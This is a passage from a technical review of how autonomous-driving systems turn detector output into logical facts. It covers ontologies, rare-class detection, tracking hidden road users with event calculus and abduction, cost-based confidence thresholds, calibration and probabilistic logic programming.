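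Unlike Wei and AbdAlmageed's eight-slot statement, this design keeps the uncertainty inside the fact. However, this makes overtaking look safer when perception is worse. With a threshold of 20, a certainty of 0.8 rules out overtaking near the intersection, but a certainty of 0.6 gives an index of 18 and permits it. The NIST team also hadn't yet connected the rule base to live data, so the work doesn't show whether sensors of the time could have recognised a school bus or a construction zone.

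### Ontologies and scene graphs

More recent vocabularies describe traffic as a whole instead of one manoeuvre. The *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) sorts the environment into six layers: roads and traffic signs, roadside structures, temporary changes to the first two, dynamic objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) turns these layers into a formal ontology of urban traffic.

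OpenXOntology covers nearly the same ground. It comes from ASAM, an industry body whose OpenX standards describe roads, manoeuvres and test scenarios, mostly for simulation. OpenXOntology itself is a "concept", not an adopted standard. It has a core of basic notions such as physical objects, a domain part for road traffic, and application parts, which so far focus on test scenarios and the operational design domain (the roads and conditions for which a driving system is designed). According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, it maps the terms of the existing standards onto each other rather than imposing a single taxonomy.

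The six-layer model describes only what an observer could physically see, and deliberately leaves out goals, values, norms and expected behaviour. It can include `red(light_4)` but not `must_stop(ego)`, so a driving system needs further predicates and rules. An ontology can define a cyclist as a kind of road user, but it doesn't include a detector to test whether object 17 is one.

*Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing layer for risk. Its ontology has modules for the static scene, time, motion events, unexpected events and risks. Software fills it with facts from perception, and 177 rules derive further facts, which go to a path planner and a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text). Of the rules, 39 infer that one road user endangers another, covering 27 types of risk. Six experts reviewed the ontology and the rules.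 If a vehicle brakes for no apparent reason, one rule infers that something unseen may be crossing in front of it. This rule can be written only because the ontology has terms for unexpected events and their causes.

This expressiveness makes the rules more vulnerable to perception errors. The risk rules have ten conditions on average and up to 20. If perception gets each condition right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that missed observations can change which rules apply, and that the system can't derive a risk that its rules don't cover.

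Scene graphs tend to use much smaller vocabularies. In *CC-SGG*, an ontology lists the classes and relations, and a grammar determines which of them may combine. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* uses eight relations: ahead, behind, left, right, near, far, approaching and moving away. It records the evidence for each one, such as a distance of 8.2 m, so a reviewer can check the relation against the measurement. *KLDrive* (2026) lets a language model answer questions about a scene, but only through queries over a fixed set of categories, statuses and relations. According to Ramdhan and colleagues, roadscene2vec covers only the standard elements of standard driving scenes.

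Even a well-chosen term can mean different things in different places. Bozzato, Eiter and colleagues (2023), in *Semantically Guided Scene Generation via Contextual Reasoning and Algebraic Measures*, treat a dog as harmless by default but as dangerous next to a crowded street. Simplified to two ASP rules, this becomes:

```
-dangerous(X) :- dog(X), not dangerous(X).
dangerous(X)  :- dog(X), crowded_street.
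```

The ontology has only 41 concepts, but with more than 50,000 objects it reaches over 3 million logical statements. It is used to generate test scenes, where speed matters little. A version of the program specialised for this task solved a full scene of more than 300 objects in about 0.67 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels almost 7 m. The general version was practical only for small scenes.

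### What the labelled data allow

A detector can report only classes that appear often enough in its training data. *nuScenes* (2019), a widely used driving dataset, labels 23 classes. Its detection task merges similar classes and drops those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which leaves ten. It combines adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian", and omits animals, debris, ambulances, police cars, strollers and wheelchairs. The tracking task also omits barriers, traffic cones and construction vehicles, leaving seven classes.

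Merging object classes affects a rule system very differently from removing them. A child labeled as a pedestrian is still on the list of facts, and the car will brake. If the detector reports nothing for a wheelchair, there may be no fact for any rule to match. In tests, human drivers have already intervened because the car failed to detect some types of object.

The obvious remedy is to train on more classes. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) does this with 18 nuScenes classes. Its best method uses a lidar detector to locate objects and a camera detector to recognize them. The table gives the method's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is lowered by missed objects and false detections.

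| Class | In the ten-class task | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | pedestrian | 89.2 |
| Construction worker | pedestrian | 63.9 |
| Stroller | absent | 45.4 |
| Child | pedestrian | 32.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | absent | 28.0 |
| Police officer | pedestrian | 16.1 |
| Debris | absent | 11.4 |

Other detectors do worse. CCF, a 2026 detector in the paper's latest comparison, averages 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. Rare classes are even harder to detect at a distance. The best method scores 18.7 for police officers within 30 m and 0.0 beyond that.

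Many of these errors are confusions between related classes. If the scoring ignores such confusions, the result for children rises from 32.1 to 44.7. Ma and colleagues suspect that perspective is partly responsible, since a small child nearby can look like a tall adult far away. In one failure, the lidar detector labeled a police officer an adult, the camera detector labeled the officer a construction worker, and the combined system used the camera's label.

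### A police officer is also a pedestrian

Better recognition of uniforms would solve only part of this problem, because the traffic rule depends on what the officer is doing. A class describes what something is, and a role describes its function in the situation. An officer crossing the street to buy lunch belongs to the class `police_officer`, but has no special role in traffic. The same officer with a raised hand in the middle of a junction can overrule a green light. A rule therefore needs both:

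```
obey(X) :- police_officer(X), directing_traffic(X).
```

The first condition depends mainly on appearance. The second requires the mapping to follow the officer's arms for a second or two and work out which lane the gesture is for. If the vocabulary has only `pedestrian`, the car will still avoid hitting the officer, but it may drive off on green against a stop signal, or wait at a red light while the officer waves it through. (Police hand signals were the subject of a Waymo recall.)

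An object's role can also change while the object stays the same. An ambulance parked outside a café is an ordinary vehicle for most rules until its siren starts. The person pushing a bicycle in the previous section usually counts as a pedestrian in law, but becomes a cyclist when they get on. Separate predicates for class and role let the mapping update each on its own evidence, instead of choosing one label for all purposes as a single class slot would require.

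### When a language model writes the rules

Language models can read a traffic code much faster than engineers can. *AutoMT* (2025), a system that generates tests for driving software, gives a model a short hand-made ontology and a document of traffic rules, and asks it to list every element of the document that the ontology lacks. Finding gaps this way takes little effort, but adding a word to the ontology doesn't enable the car to detect what the word refers to. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* starts from a narrower set of Highway Code provisions, on speed, following distance and priority.

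*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the list of terms fixed and lets a language model write rules with them. Its system, TraCS, predicts the movements of other road users. A neural network proposes six paths for the next six seconds and gives each a probability. A logic program calculates how well each path complies with traffic rules, and TraCS shifts probability towards the more compliant paths.

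One language model receives a rule in plain English and the list of terms, and writes the program. The list contains lanes and lane markings, intersections, crossings, five kinds of road user, ten predicates such as `over`, `enters` and `distance`, and the road user's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning. A second language model checks whether the program matches the English rule, and a compiler checks the syntax. The first model revises the program until it passes both checks.

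According to the judge's instructions, the list isn't sufficient for every rule because lane position, turn signals and pedestrian intent are "not directly observable". The judge should therefore accept a reasonable approximation and reject a program only for definite errors, such as a reversed condition or an undefined term. This is sensible, since revising a program can't add a turn signal to the list, but it means that an accepted program may not be equivalent to the traffic rule. The list also has no traffic lights or stop signs, yet one syntax example in the instructions defines `near_stop_sign` as being on the road within 15 m of a vehicle. The example is only meant to show how to join two conditions, but a reader who saw the name in a list of facts would wrongly conclude that there was a stop sign nearby.

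Translating English rules into programs is no longer the main difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for all the test rules at the first attempt. One rule allows pedestrians onto the road only within 5 m of a crossing. The generated program accepts a position if the road user isn't a pedestrian, isn't on the road, or is less than 5 m from a crossing. This matches the English rule exactly, but the rule is a poor predictor of what people do. Someone about to cross 20 m from the nearest crossing has a compliant path along the pavement and a non-compliant one into the road. The program favours the pavement, although the car most needs to anticipate the path into the road. The same English rule limits pedestrians to 5 km/h, but moving pedestrians in *nuScenes* average 4.7 km/h, so many people break it just by walking briskly.

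Kohaut and colleagues anticipated such mismatches and trained a small network to turn the rules on or off for each scene. With this gate, TraCS reduced the main error measure by 0.2 to 0.3% for three prediction networks on almost 25,000 test cases. In the tenth of cases where the original predictions were worst, the gains were 9 to 19 times the average. Without the gate, the rules increased the error by 0.4 to 4%. A perfect gate, chosen with hindsight, would have reduced it by 2 to 6%. The rules therefore contain useful information, but the trained gate doesn't yet reliably identify the cases where they help.

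### How many terms are enough?

A small vocabulary is useful because people can check it. Ten classes and eight two-place relations allow 800 combinations of the form class, relation, class, and a team could review every one. With 23 classes and the same relations, there are 4,232. But reviewers could confirm that every term in the ten-class list works and still not notice that wheelchairs are missing. A large vocabulary includes more such classes, but the detector often gets the added facts wrong.

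A class hierarchy eases the conflict. Ma and colleagues train their detector to give each object three labels, such as child, pedestrian and object, and then discard the two general ones at test time. A rule system should keep the general labels. It could assert `pedestrian(17)` on ordinary evidence and add `child(17)` only on strong evidence. If braking depends on `pedestrian`, and `child` only widens the margin, a car that mistakes a child for an adult leaves a smaller margin but can still brake.

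This doesn't work for the police officer, because the special rule contradicts the general one. The officer's signal overrides the light. Engineers have to check whether the detector can recognise classes like this at the distance the rule requires. Given the stopping distances in the previous section, recognition within 30 m could be early enough at 10 m/s, if it were reliable. At 20 m/s the car needs 43 m, and at that range the best detector in the comparison scored zero for police officers.

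## How does a fact survive when a road user is hidden or a detection fails?

A detector can recognise a police officer in one frame and miss the same officer in the next. New detections arrive with every frame, often ten or more times a second, but traffic rules deal with situations that last longer than a frame. A car can only give way to the driver who reached the junction first if it keeps track of that driver for several seconds. It also must not turn across a cyclist's path just because a lorry is hiding the cyclist.

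Suchan and colleagues introduce their 2019 tracking method with a similar scene. The car in front signals right while a cyclist rides ahead of it on the right-hand side. As the car turns, it hides the cyclist, who reappears a little later. Such gaps are common. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *BeyondSight* that about 30% of the road users in the nuScenes dataset return no lidar or radar signal at any moment, some because they are hidden and others because they are out of range.

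### Starting afresh in every frame

The simplest mapping discards all its facts after each frame and builds new ones from the next detections, so it never holds an outdated fact. But if a lorry hides the cyclist for two seconds, there is no detection and so no fact, and under the closed-world assumption the rules treat that stretch of road as empty. The same happens when the cyclist is in plain view but the detection score falls just below the threshold.

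This mapping also loses each object's identity, because detectors number their outputs separately in each frame. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020), the extended version of the 2019 paper, gives an example in which `det_1` is a bus in frame 235 and a car in frame 268. Without a lasting identity for each object, the mapping can't be used to calculate speed from successive positions or to record who arrived first at a stop line.

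If every fact were kept forever, the rule system would still treat a junction as blocked by a car that drove off a minute ago. The mapping therefore needs a criterion for when a fact should end.

### Facts that last until an event ends them

The event calculus, a logic devised by Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, provides one. It separates events, which happen at a particular time, from fluents, which are facts that can change. Events initiate and terminate fluents, and a fluent continues to hold if no event terminates it. In simplified ASP:

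```
holds(F,T+1) :- occurs(E,T), initiates(E,F).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), time(T), not ended(F,T).
ended(F,T)   :- occurs(E,T), terminates(E,F).
```

The second rule expresses inertia, meaning that a fact holds until an event ends it. The rule uses negation as failure, but here missing information keeps a fact on the list instead of removing a hazard. A gap in the detections isn't an event, so it can't end a fact by itself. The program has to find an event that explains the gap.

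### Explaining a missing car

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. *Visual Explanation by High-Level Abduction* (Suchan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) applied it to moving objects in video, but that program tracked everything first and explained it afterwards, which was too slow for live use. The group's 2019 method tracks and explains together, one frame at a time. The extended paper works through a scene in which a car passes behind a bus.

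For each existing track, a Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from a series of noisy measurements, predicts a box for the new frame. The program then compares every predicted box with every detected one. Its measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. In frame 235 the tracks of the bus and the car are both active, and the facts include:

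```
det(det_1, bus, 99).
trk(trk_12, bus).
trk(trk_13, car).
iou(trk_12, det_1, 88079).
iou(trk_13, det_1, 3022).
```

Here 88079 stands for an IoU of 0.88, so the bus is almost exactly where the filter predicted. The car's predicted box touches only the edge of the detected bus, and no detection matches the car.

The solver now has to decide what to do with each track. A choice rule lists the options and requires exactly one of them:

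```
1 { assign(Trk,Det) : det(Det,_,_) ;
    resume(Trk,Det) : det(Det,_,_) ;
    halt(Trk) ; end(Trk) ; ignore_trk(Trk) } 1 :- trk(Trk,_).
```

A second choice rule selects what happens to each detection, which can continue an active track, resume a halted one, start a new one or go unused.

Constraints then allow a detection to continue a track only if the track is active, the confidence score and the IoU exceed their thresholds, and the types match. They allow a track to end only if it is already halted, so no object can vanish from the list in the first frame where the detector misses it.

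The solver must also explain every halted track, either as an object hidden behind another tracked object or as a missed detection. An object can count as hidden only if the two predicted boxes overlap and both objects were visible until then. Among the remaining combinations, the solver picks the one with the greatest total overlap and breaks ties by the lowest penalty. Starting or ending a track adds a penalty of 5 and resuming one adds 1, which favours giving a reappearing car its old identity.

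For the car and the bus, the program prints:

```
halt(trk_13)    occurs_at(hides_behind(trk_13,trk_12),235)
resume(trk_13,det_1)
                occurs_at(unhides_from_behind(trk_13,trk_12),268)
```

The car keeps the number 13 through 33 frames without a detection. During those frames, the event calculus keeps the car's visibility at `not_visible`, so the rule system still has a fact about it.

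The second explanation, `missing_detections`, helps with the motorcycle that scored 0.29 in an earlier section. If the program was already tracking it, the low score halts the track but doesn't delete it. The method can't help with a motorcycle that has never scored above the threshold, because there is no track to halt.

The test for whether a car is hidden is rather loose. The car's predicted box is 181 pixels wide, and only 59 of them overlap the bus's predicted box. So if the detector missed a visible car beside a bus, the program could report that the car was hidden. This makes little difference to braking, but it could mislead an accident investigator about why the car wasn't detected.

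### Predicting where a hidden car will reappear

In another scene, a car turning left hides a second car, which later reappears in front of the ego vehicle. The program reports `hides_behind(trk_41,trk_3)` in frame 179. A further rule then predicts when the hidden car will come out, assuming that it keeps moving as before, and calculates its position at that time:

```
PosX = X + MovX*T1,  PosY = Y + MovY*T1
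```

X and Y are the last position, MovX and MovY the movement per frame, and T1 the number of frames. Both papers print `MovX` in the second formula as well, which appears to be a slip. The predicted position is (738, 495), and the car's box was last at (631, 471), so it moves 107 pixels across and 24 down. If the program had really used the horizontal movement twice, the two shifts would be equal. (The printed prediction also names `trk_2` as the hiding car, where `trk_3` is evidently meant.)

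The program predicts that the car will appear in frame 202, 23 frames later. If that is soon enough and the predicted position is in front of the ego vehicle, a last rule issues a warning, which the controller could use to slow down. At ten frames per second, the warning would come 2.3 seconds ahead. This is just early enough for a car travelling at 10 m/s, which needs about 2.2 seconds to stop with the reaction time and braking used in earlier sections. At 30 frames per second, the warning would come less than 0.8 seconds ahead.

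The prediction is in pixels, so it doesn't give the distance to the hidden car. Steering the ego vehicle also shifts every box in the image, even those of parked cars. A driving system would do better to make the same prediction in ground coordinates.

### When the class label changes

Requiring matching types prevents a car's track from jumping to a pedestrian in front of it, but it also breaks a track when the detector gives the same object a new label. The extended paper gives data for one frame in which two detections apparently describe the same vehicle, one as a car with a score of 75 and the other as a truck with a score of 52. An existing car track overlaps the car detection with an IoU of 0.84 and the truck detection with 0.51, and only the car detection can continue the track.

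If the next frame contains only the truck, the program treats the car as a missed detection and halts its track. It also starts a new track for the truck if the truck's box is large enough and has a high enough confidence score. The list now has two vehicles instead of one, and the truck has no speed history. Switching the person pushing a bicycle from `bicycle` to `pedestrian` would discard the sideways speed that revealed the conflict. A similar loss of tracking history contributed to the Tempe crash.

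The printed rules make this easy to repair because they test the types through a separate predicate, `match_type`. Engineers could declare some pairs of classes compatible:

```
match_type(bicycle, pedestrian).
match_type(pedestrian, bicycle).
```

The track would then keep its number and motion while its class changes. Requiring more overlap for such matches would make sense, because a cyclist's track could otherwise move to a pedestrian standing nearby.

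### Results on recorded video

Suchan and colleagues compared their tracker with and without abduction on KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives, and on videos of pedestrians from the MOT benchmark. Each cell shows the result without abduction first, then the result with it.

| | KITTI cars | KITTI pedestrians | MOT 2017 | MOT 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy (%) | 45.72 → 50.5 | 28.71 → 32.57 | 41.4 → 46.2 | 49.5 → 50.7 |
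| Identity switches | 1,097 → 165 | 539 → 115 | 779 → 800 | 36,560 → 17,658 |
| False positives | 785 → 1,311 | 1,261 → 1,899 | 4,877 → 5,195 | 5,271 → 4,120 |
| Missed objects | 11,182 → 10,439 | 6,119 → 5,477 | 60,164 → 54,421 | 531,529 → 537,427 |

Tracking accuracy is 100% minus missed objects, false positives and identity switches as a share of all labelled objects, counted frame by frame. For KITTI cars, fewer identity switches raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and fewer missed objects raised it by 3.1, while extra false positives lowered it by 2.2. The largest gain therefore came from cars keeping their identity, which rules about lasting objects depend on. On MOT 2017, however, identity switches rose slightly and the whole gain came from fewer missed objects. Suchan and colleagues attribute the small gain on MOT 2020 to the raised cameras, from which few people are fully hidden.

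False positives on KITTI cars rose by two thirds. In each case the program listed a car where the annotators had marked none, which could make the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily. Some may have been real cars that the program correctly placed behind an obstacle. Papais and colleagues point out that the standard nuScenes evaluation counts such predictions as errors, but Suchan and colleagues don't report how many of their false positives were hidden cars.

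These results are now mainly of historical interest. The KITTI tests used YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and the baseline was a basic tracker that did not use objects' appearance. Improving tracking wasn't the aim of the work, and nobody used the resulting facts to drive a car.

The solver's speed was a more serious limit. The table shows how long the solver took per frame on artificial data and how far a car at 10 m/s travels in that time.

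| Tracks | Time per frame | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 ms | 0.2 m |
| 10 | 31 ms | 0.3 m |
| 20 | 62 ms | 0.6 m |
| 50 | 512 ms | 5 m |
| 100 | 3,996 ms | 40 m |

According to the papers, the system handles 20 objects at 30 frames per second, but 62 ms per frame is only about 16 frames per second. On KITTI it ran at about 34 frames per second. It would have been too slow for a busy crossing with 50 people.

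### Faster solvers and better matching

Le-Phuoc, Eiter and Le-Tuan (2021), in *A Scalable Reasoning and Learning Approach for Neural-Symbolic Stream Fusion*, attribute the slowdown to restarting the solver in every frame. Their system, SSR, keeps the solver running and reuses earlier work. They also object that the 2019 method requires users to choose suitable penalties by hand. SSR learns these from labelled video instead. Another rule compares appearance, so that a white car hidden for three frames can get its old number back.

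With YOLOv3 detections on KITTI, SSR reached 67% accuracy at 22 frames per second. SORT, a standard tracker that uses a Kalman filter and box overlap, reached 51% at 25 frames per second. DeepSORT, which adds appearance features, reached 59% but ran at only 6 frames per second. The KITTI frames contained at most ten labelled objects, and frames from a second dataset contained at most 30, so the tests don't show how well SSR performs with 50 or 100.

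The original group released its framework as open software with *ASP-Driven Visual Commonsense* (Suchan, Bhatt and Monsen, 2025). The new version tightens the conditions for resuming a hidden car's track. The rules printed in 2020 required only that a detection have the right type and enough confidence, wherever it was in the image. A different car entering at the far side could have taken over the hidden car's identity, especially since the rules penalized resuming a track less than starting one. In the 2025 version, the detection must also overlap the object that was hiding the car and lie within range of the car's estimated position.

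Suchan and colleagues repeat the earlier 46.2% on MOT 2017 for the abduction method. They report 62.0% for an extension with appearance features and learned weights, but that figure comes from a validation split, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The basic tracker runs at more than 200 frames per second without abduction, so explaining disappearances still takes much of the computing time.

Neural networks can also learn to keep track of hidden objects. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) stores an object's appearance separately from its position. When the evidence for the object falls below one threshold, the model freezes the appearance but lets the position keep changing, and it resumes normal updates only above a second, higher threshold. This applies the hysteresis described earlier to visibility. The model learns where hidden objects go from where they reappear, without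 labels. In computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, it gave reappearing objects their old identity after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for the model it builds on. Matching by appearance doesn't require a stable class label, which would help with the vehicle whose label switches between car and truck.

### How long should a hidden road user stay on the list?

Papais and colleagues define object permanence as the condition that a car must keep representing every road user its sensors have observed while that road user is unobservable. The condition has no time limit, so taken literally, a car would have to keep representing every road user it had ever passed. The rules printed in 2020 have no time limit for halted tracks either.

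A timer can keep a fact in place after detections stop. In an example rule from Le-Phuoc and colleagues, a car counts as having left the camera's view after five time points without a confident detection. At ten frames per second that is half a second, which is too short for the cyclist behind the lorry. The solver can break this rule for a penalty, but any fixed limit can be too short, because the length of an occlusion depends on the obstacle and on how everyone is moving.

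A safer method is to consider everywhere the hidden person could be by now. If a cyclist was riding at 4 m/s when a lorry blocked the view, then two seconds later the cyclist would be 8 m further on at constant speed, 10 m after accelerating at 1 m/s², or stopped after 2.7 m if braking at 3 m/s². A single fact about the predicted position leaves out this range of more than 7 m. The mapping could instead assert `possibly_occupied` for every part of the road within the range, and remove the cyclist only when the sensors have seen that all of it is empty, which is the explicit negation described in the first section.

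BeyondSight, a driving system by Papais and colleagues, learns to keep track of hidden road users. One part of its network predicts where every known road user is now without using the new images. A second part updates the road users from those images, and a third combines the two results. The network learns from nuScenes recordings in which the researchers filled in the paths of hidden road users. Average precision for hidden road users, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.249. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.61 to 0.54 m.

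The improvement from zero to 0.249 is large partly because the original system had never been trained to keep hidden road users, and 0.249 is still low. The benchmark also leaves out abrupt manoeuvres behind an obstacle, such as a cyclist swerving while out of sight, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the recordings. Smooth predictions are most likely to be wrong in these cases.

### Road users the car has never seen

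None of these methods can preserve a fact about a child who has been hidden behind a parked van from the start. The car needs other evidence, such as the behaviour of visible road users. Liu and colleagues use this kind of evidence in their rule about unexplained braking. In one of their scenes, a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly while a pedestrian is hidden from the ego vehicle. The rule fires, and the vision-language model selects strong braking in the same lane. Another system, KnowVal, found rules about pedestrians because it had detected a crosswalk, but it slowed only gently.

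The program again uses abduction, this time inferring a hidden person to explain another driver's behaviour. A detector error is relatively harmless here, because if the detector misses a visible cause, the program infers a hidden one and the car still slows down.

When no other road user reacts, the car has to reason from the blocked view. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) derives a predicate `Occludes(X,Y)` from the order of objects in the car's view and includes occlusion in the safety rules used to train an emergency braking system. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), the car keeps many weighted guesses about a hidden pedestrian's position and intentions. In simulation, it had fewer collisions than reactive, rule-based and reinforcement-learning alternatives.

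If a car had to allow for someone behind every obstacle, it would barely move in a street full of parked vans. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) uses the car's earlier observations to rule out some of these possibilities. If a stretch of road was visibly empty a second ago, a hidden vehicle can be there now only if it could have arrived from another hidden area. A longer record of observations can rule out more possibilities but never adds any. The method then searches the remaining possibilities for the hidden vehicle that would be most dangerous even if the ego vehicle responded as well as it could.

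## What happens to the detector's uncertainty?

Even when a road user is in view, the detector spreads its score over several classes, and the mapping has to turn those scores into facts. For the person pushing a bicycle, the scores were 0.62 for bicycle, 0.30 for pedestrian and 0.08 for anything else.

If the mapping keeps only the top class, it asserts `class(17, bicycle)`, and the rules for pedestrians treat a 0.30 chance of a pedestrian as zero. A threshold of 0.6 makes this worse, because the mapping deletes the fact when neither class reaches it. This happens if the bicycle score falls from 0.62 to 0.58 and the pedestrian score rises from 0.30 to 0.34, even though the two scores still add up to 0.92.

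Errors also accumulate across the conditions of a rule, as with the ten-condition risk rules of Liu and colleagues. If five facts are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time. Errors are seldom independent, however. The figure can be as high as 95% if they all occur together, for example because of fog, and it falls to 75% if they never coincide. A list of plain facts includes no confidence values, so a conclusion from five uncertain facts cannot be distinguished from one based on five reliable facts.

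### Choosing a threshold by cost

A threshold of 0.6 sounds cautious, but that depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a fact is true. Asserting a false fact costs C_false, for example one needless braking. Leaving out a true one costs C_miss, for example a collision. If correct choices cost nothing, then:

```
expected cost of asserting:    (1 - p) × C_false
expected cost of leaving out:  p × C_miss
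assert if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)
```

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01. A threshold of 0.6 would be right only if a false alarm cost 1.5 times as much as a miss, which is absurd when a person may be in front of the car. At 0.01, the mapping would assert both `bicycle` and `pedestrian` for object 17, and the motorcycle that scored 0.29 would stay on the list.

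The right threshold depends on the rule that uses the fact. A 0.7 chance that an object is a police officer is high enough for obeying a signal to stop, because stopping for the wrong person does little harm, but far too low for driving through a red light because the person waved. If that mistake is 100 times as harmful as waiting needlessly, the threshold is 0.99. A single fact `police_officer(17)` can't work for both rules, so the mapping must produce either two facts with different thresholds or the probability itself.

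Very low thresholds make the car brake too much. Of the detections with a probability of exactly 0.01, 99 in 100 are false. If the detector reports ten boxes per kilometre with a probability of 0.02, a car that brakes for all of them will brake unnecessarily almost ten times per kilometre. C_false is then no longer small, because the drivers behind have to brake too and one of them may fail to.

A graded response reduces the problem. If the penalty for a miss is still 100, the penalty might be 1 for easing off the accelerator unnecessarily and 20 for braking hard unnecessarily. The probability thresholds are then about 0.01 for easing off and 20/120, or about 0.17, for hard braking. Easing off also gives the detector a few more frames in which the probability can rise or fall.

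### Calibration

The formula needs a probability, but a detector's confidence score may not be one. A detector is calibrated if about 30% of its detections with a score of 0.3 are correct, and likewise for every other score. To check this, engineers group detections from labelled recordings by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax function turns them into scores that add up to 1. Engineers choose the constant that best fits a separate set of labelled data. With a constant of 2, the scores for object 17 would become 0.49, 0.34 and 0.17. A mapping that uses only the top class would give the same result, because bicycle would still score highest, but a mapping with a threshold of 0.6 would give a different result, because bicycle's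 score would no longer reach it.

Thresholds as low as 0.01 are hard to check. If 1,000 such detections each have a 1% chance of being a real object, about 10 should be real, but chance alone can easily produce 4 or 16, so the measured rate might be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. A detector calibrated in clear weather may be overconfident in fog. Calibration also can't help if the detector outputs no box for a motorcycle, because there is no score to correct.

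### A lane that is clear for lack of evidence

The closed-world assumption turns that missing box into a conclusion. In one scene for AUTO-DISCERN, the research system whose justifications mention a lack of evidence, the car has to merge into the left lane in heavy city traffic. Shortened, the proof that Kothawade and colleagues print for the lane change is:

```
change_lane_left
  the car intends to merge into the left lane
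  no evidence against changing lane, because
    left_lane_clear, because
      no evidence for neg_lane_clear (lane 2, distance 10), because
        no evidence of a 'class' fact for anything
        other than bicycle, bike, car, pedestrian
```

The only positive fact here is the car's own intention. Every statement about the lane comes from negation as failure. Kothawade and colleagues annotated their test frames by hand, so the missing facts presumably meant that the lane was empty. With a live detector, the rule engine could produce the same proof if the detector had given a motorcycle too low a score or a camera had failed.

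If `class` lists the known kinds of object, as its name implies, the last line means that a detected object of an unlisted kind wouldn't block the lane either.

The first section described explicit negation, which requires proof that a lane is empty. It helps to give the case in between a name as well, so that rules can respond to it:

```
clear(L)    :- free_space(L), not occupied(L).
unknown(L)  :- not free_space(L), not occupied(L).
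change_left :- clear(left_lane).
slow_down   :- merging, unknown(left_lane).
```

The mapping asserts `free_space` only if the sensors have measured the free space, for instance with lidar pulses that reached the road surface across the whole stretch. If the detector misses a motorcycle and nothing has measured the space, the lane is marked unknown instead of clear, and the car slows down and scans again.

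Requiring positive evidence that a lane is free also has a drawback. Here a false fact can cause a collision, so the threshold formula gives 100/101, or about 0.99. This is hard to reach if the car checks the lane square by square. A stretch of lane 10 m long and 3.5 m wide contains 140 squares with half-metre sides. If the car is 99.9% sure that each square is free and the errors are independent, it is only 87% sure that the whole stretch is free, so it would never merge. A real vehicle covers many squares at once, so it makes more sense to estimate the probability for the stretch as a whole.

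### Probabilities attached to facts

Instead of choosing a threshold before the rules run, a program can carry the probabilities through them. ProbLog is a logic programming language that does this, and in *DeepProbLog* (2018), Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues extended it so that a neural network supplies the probabilities. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *NeurASP*, did the same for answer set programming. In NeurASP's notation, slightly simplified, object 17 could look like this:

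```
nn(label(1,17), [bicycle, pedestrian, other]).
nn(enters(1,17), [yes, no]).
brake :- label(1,17,bicycle),    enters(1,17,yes).
brake :- label(1,17,pedestrian), enters(1,17,yes).
```

The first two lines mean that one network chooses exactly one of three classes and another chooses yes or no. The solver multiplies the probabilities within each of the six combinations, then adds the products for those that lead to `brake`. If the chance of entering the lane is 0.9, the result is 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83. It stays at 0.83 when the bicycle score falls to 0.58 and the pedestrian score rises to 0.34, the change that deleted the fact earlier. The planner can then compare 0.83 with a threshold based on how bad a wrong decision would be.

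Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the facts are independent. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, define each probabilistic fact as an independent random variable. In a car, this assumption can fail because one blurred image can degrade both the classification and the estimate of movement. NeurASP also assumes that if one combination of facts has several answer sets, they are equally probable. With the rules `go :- not wait` and `wait :- not go`, it therefore gives `go` exactly half of the combination's probability, although nothing about traffic justifies that split.

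Yang and colleagues tested NeurASP mainly on puzzles. After training on 15 pictures of Sudoku boards, a network read only 15% of new boards without a mistake. When the program also required that the board have a solution, the figure rose to 71%. With 25 training pictures, the figure was 100% with or without this requirement, so the rules helped most where the network was weak. Adding a rule can also lower accuracy. In a shortest-path task, training with three kinds of constraint raised accuracy from 22.4% to 40.1%, but adding a fourth, equally true constraint lowered it to 22.7%.

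The example closest to driving, from NeurASP, uses photographs of people and toy cars. Its rules classify an object labelled "car" as a toy if its box is smaller than a person's even though the object is nearer the camera. This works on the two photographs in the paper. On a road, a real car right beside the ego vehicle might have only one corner in the picture. Its small, low box would meet the same conditions, so a program that ignored toys would ignore the nearest car.

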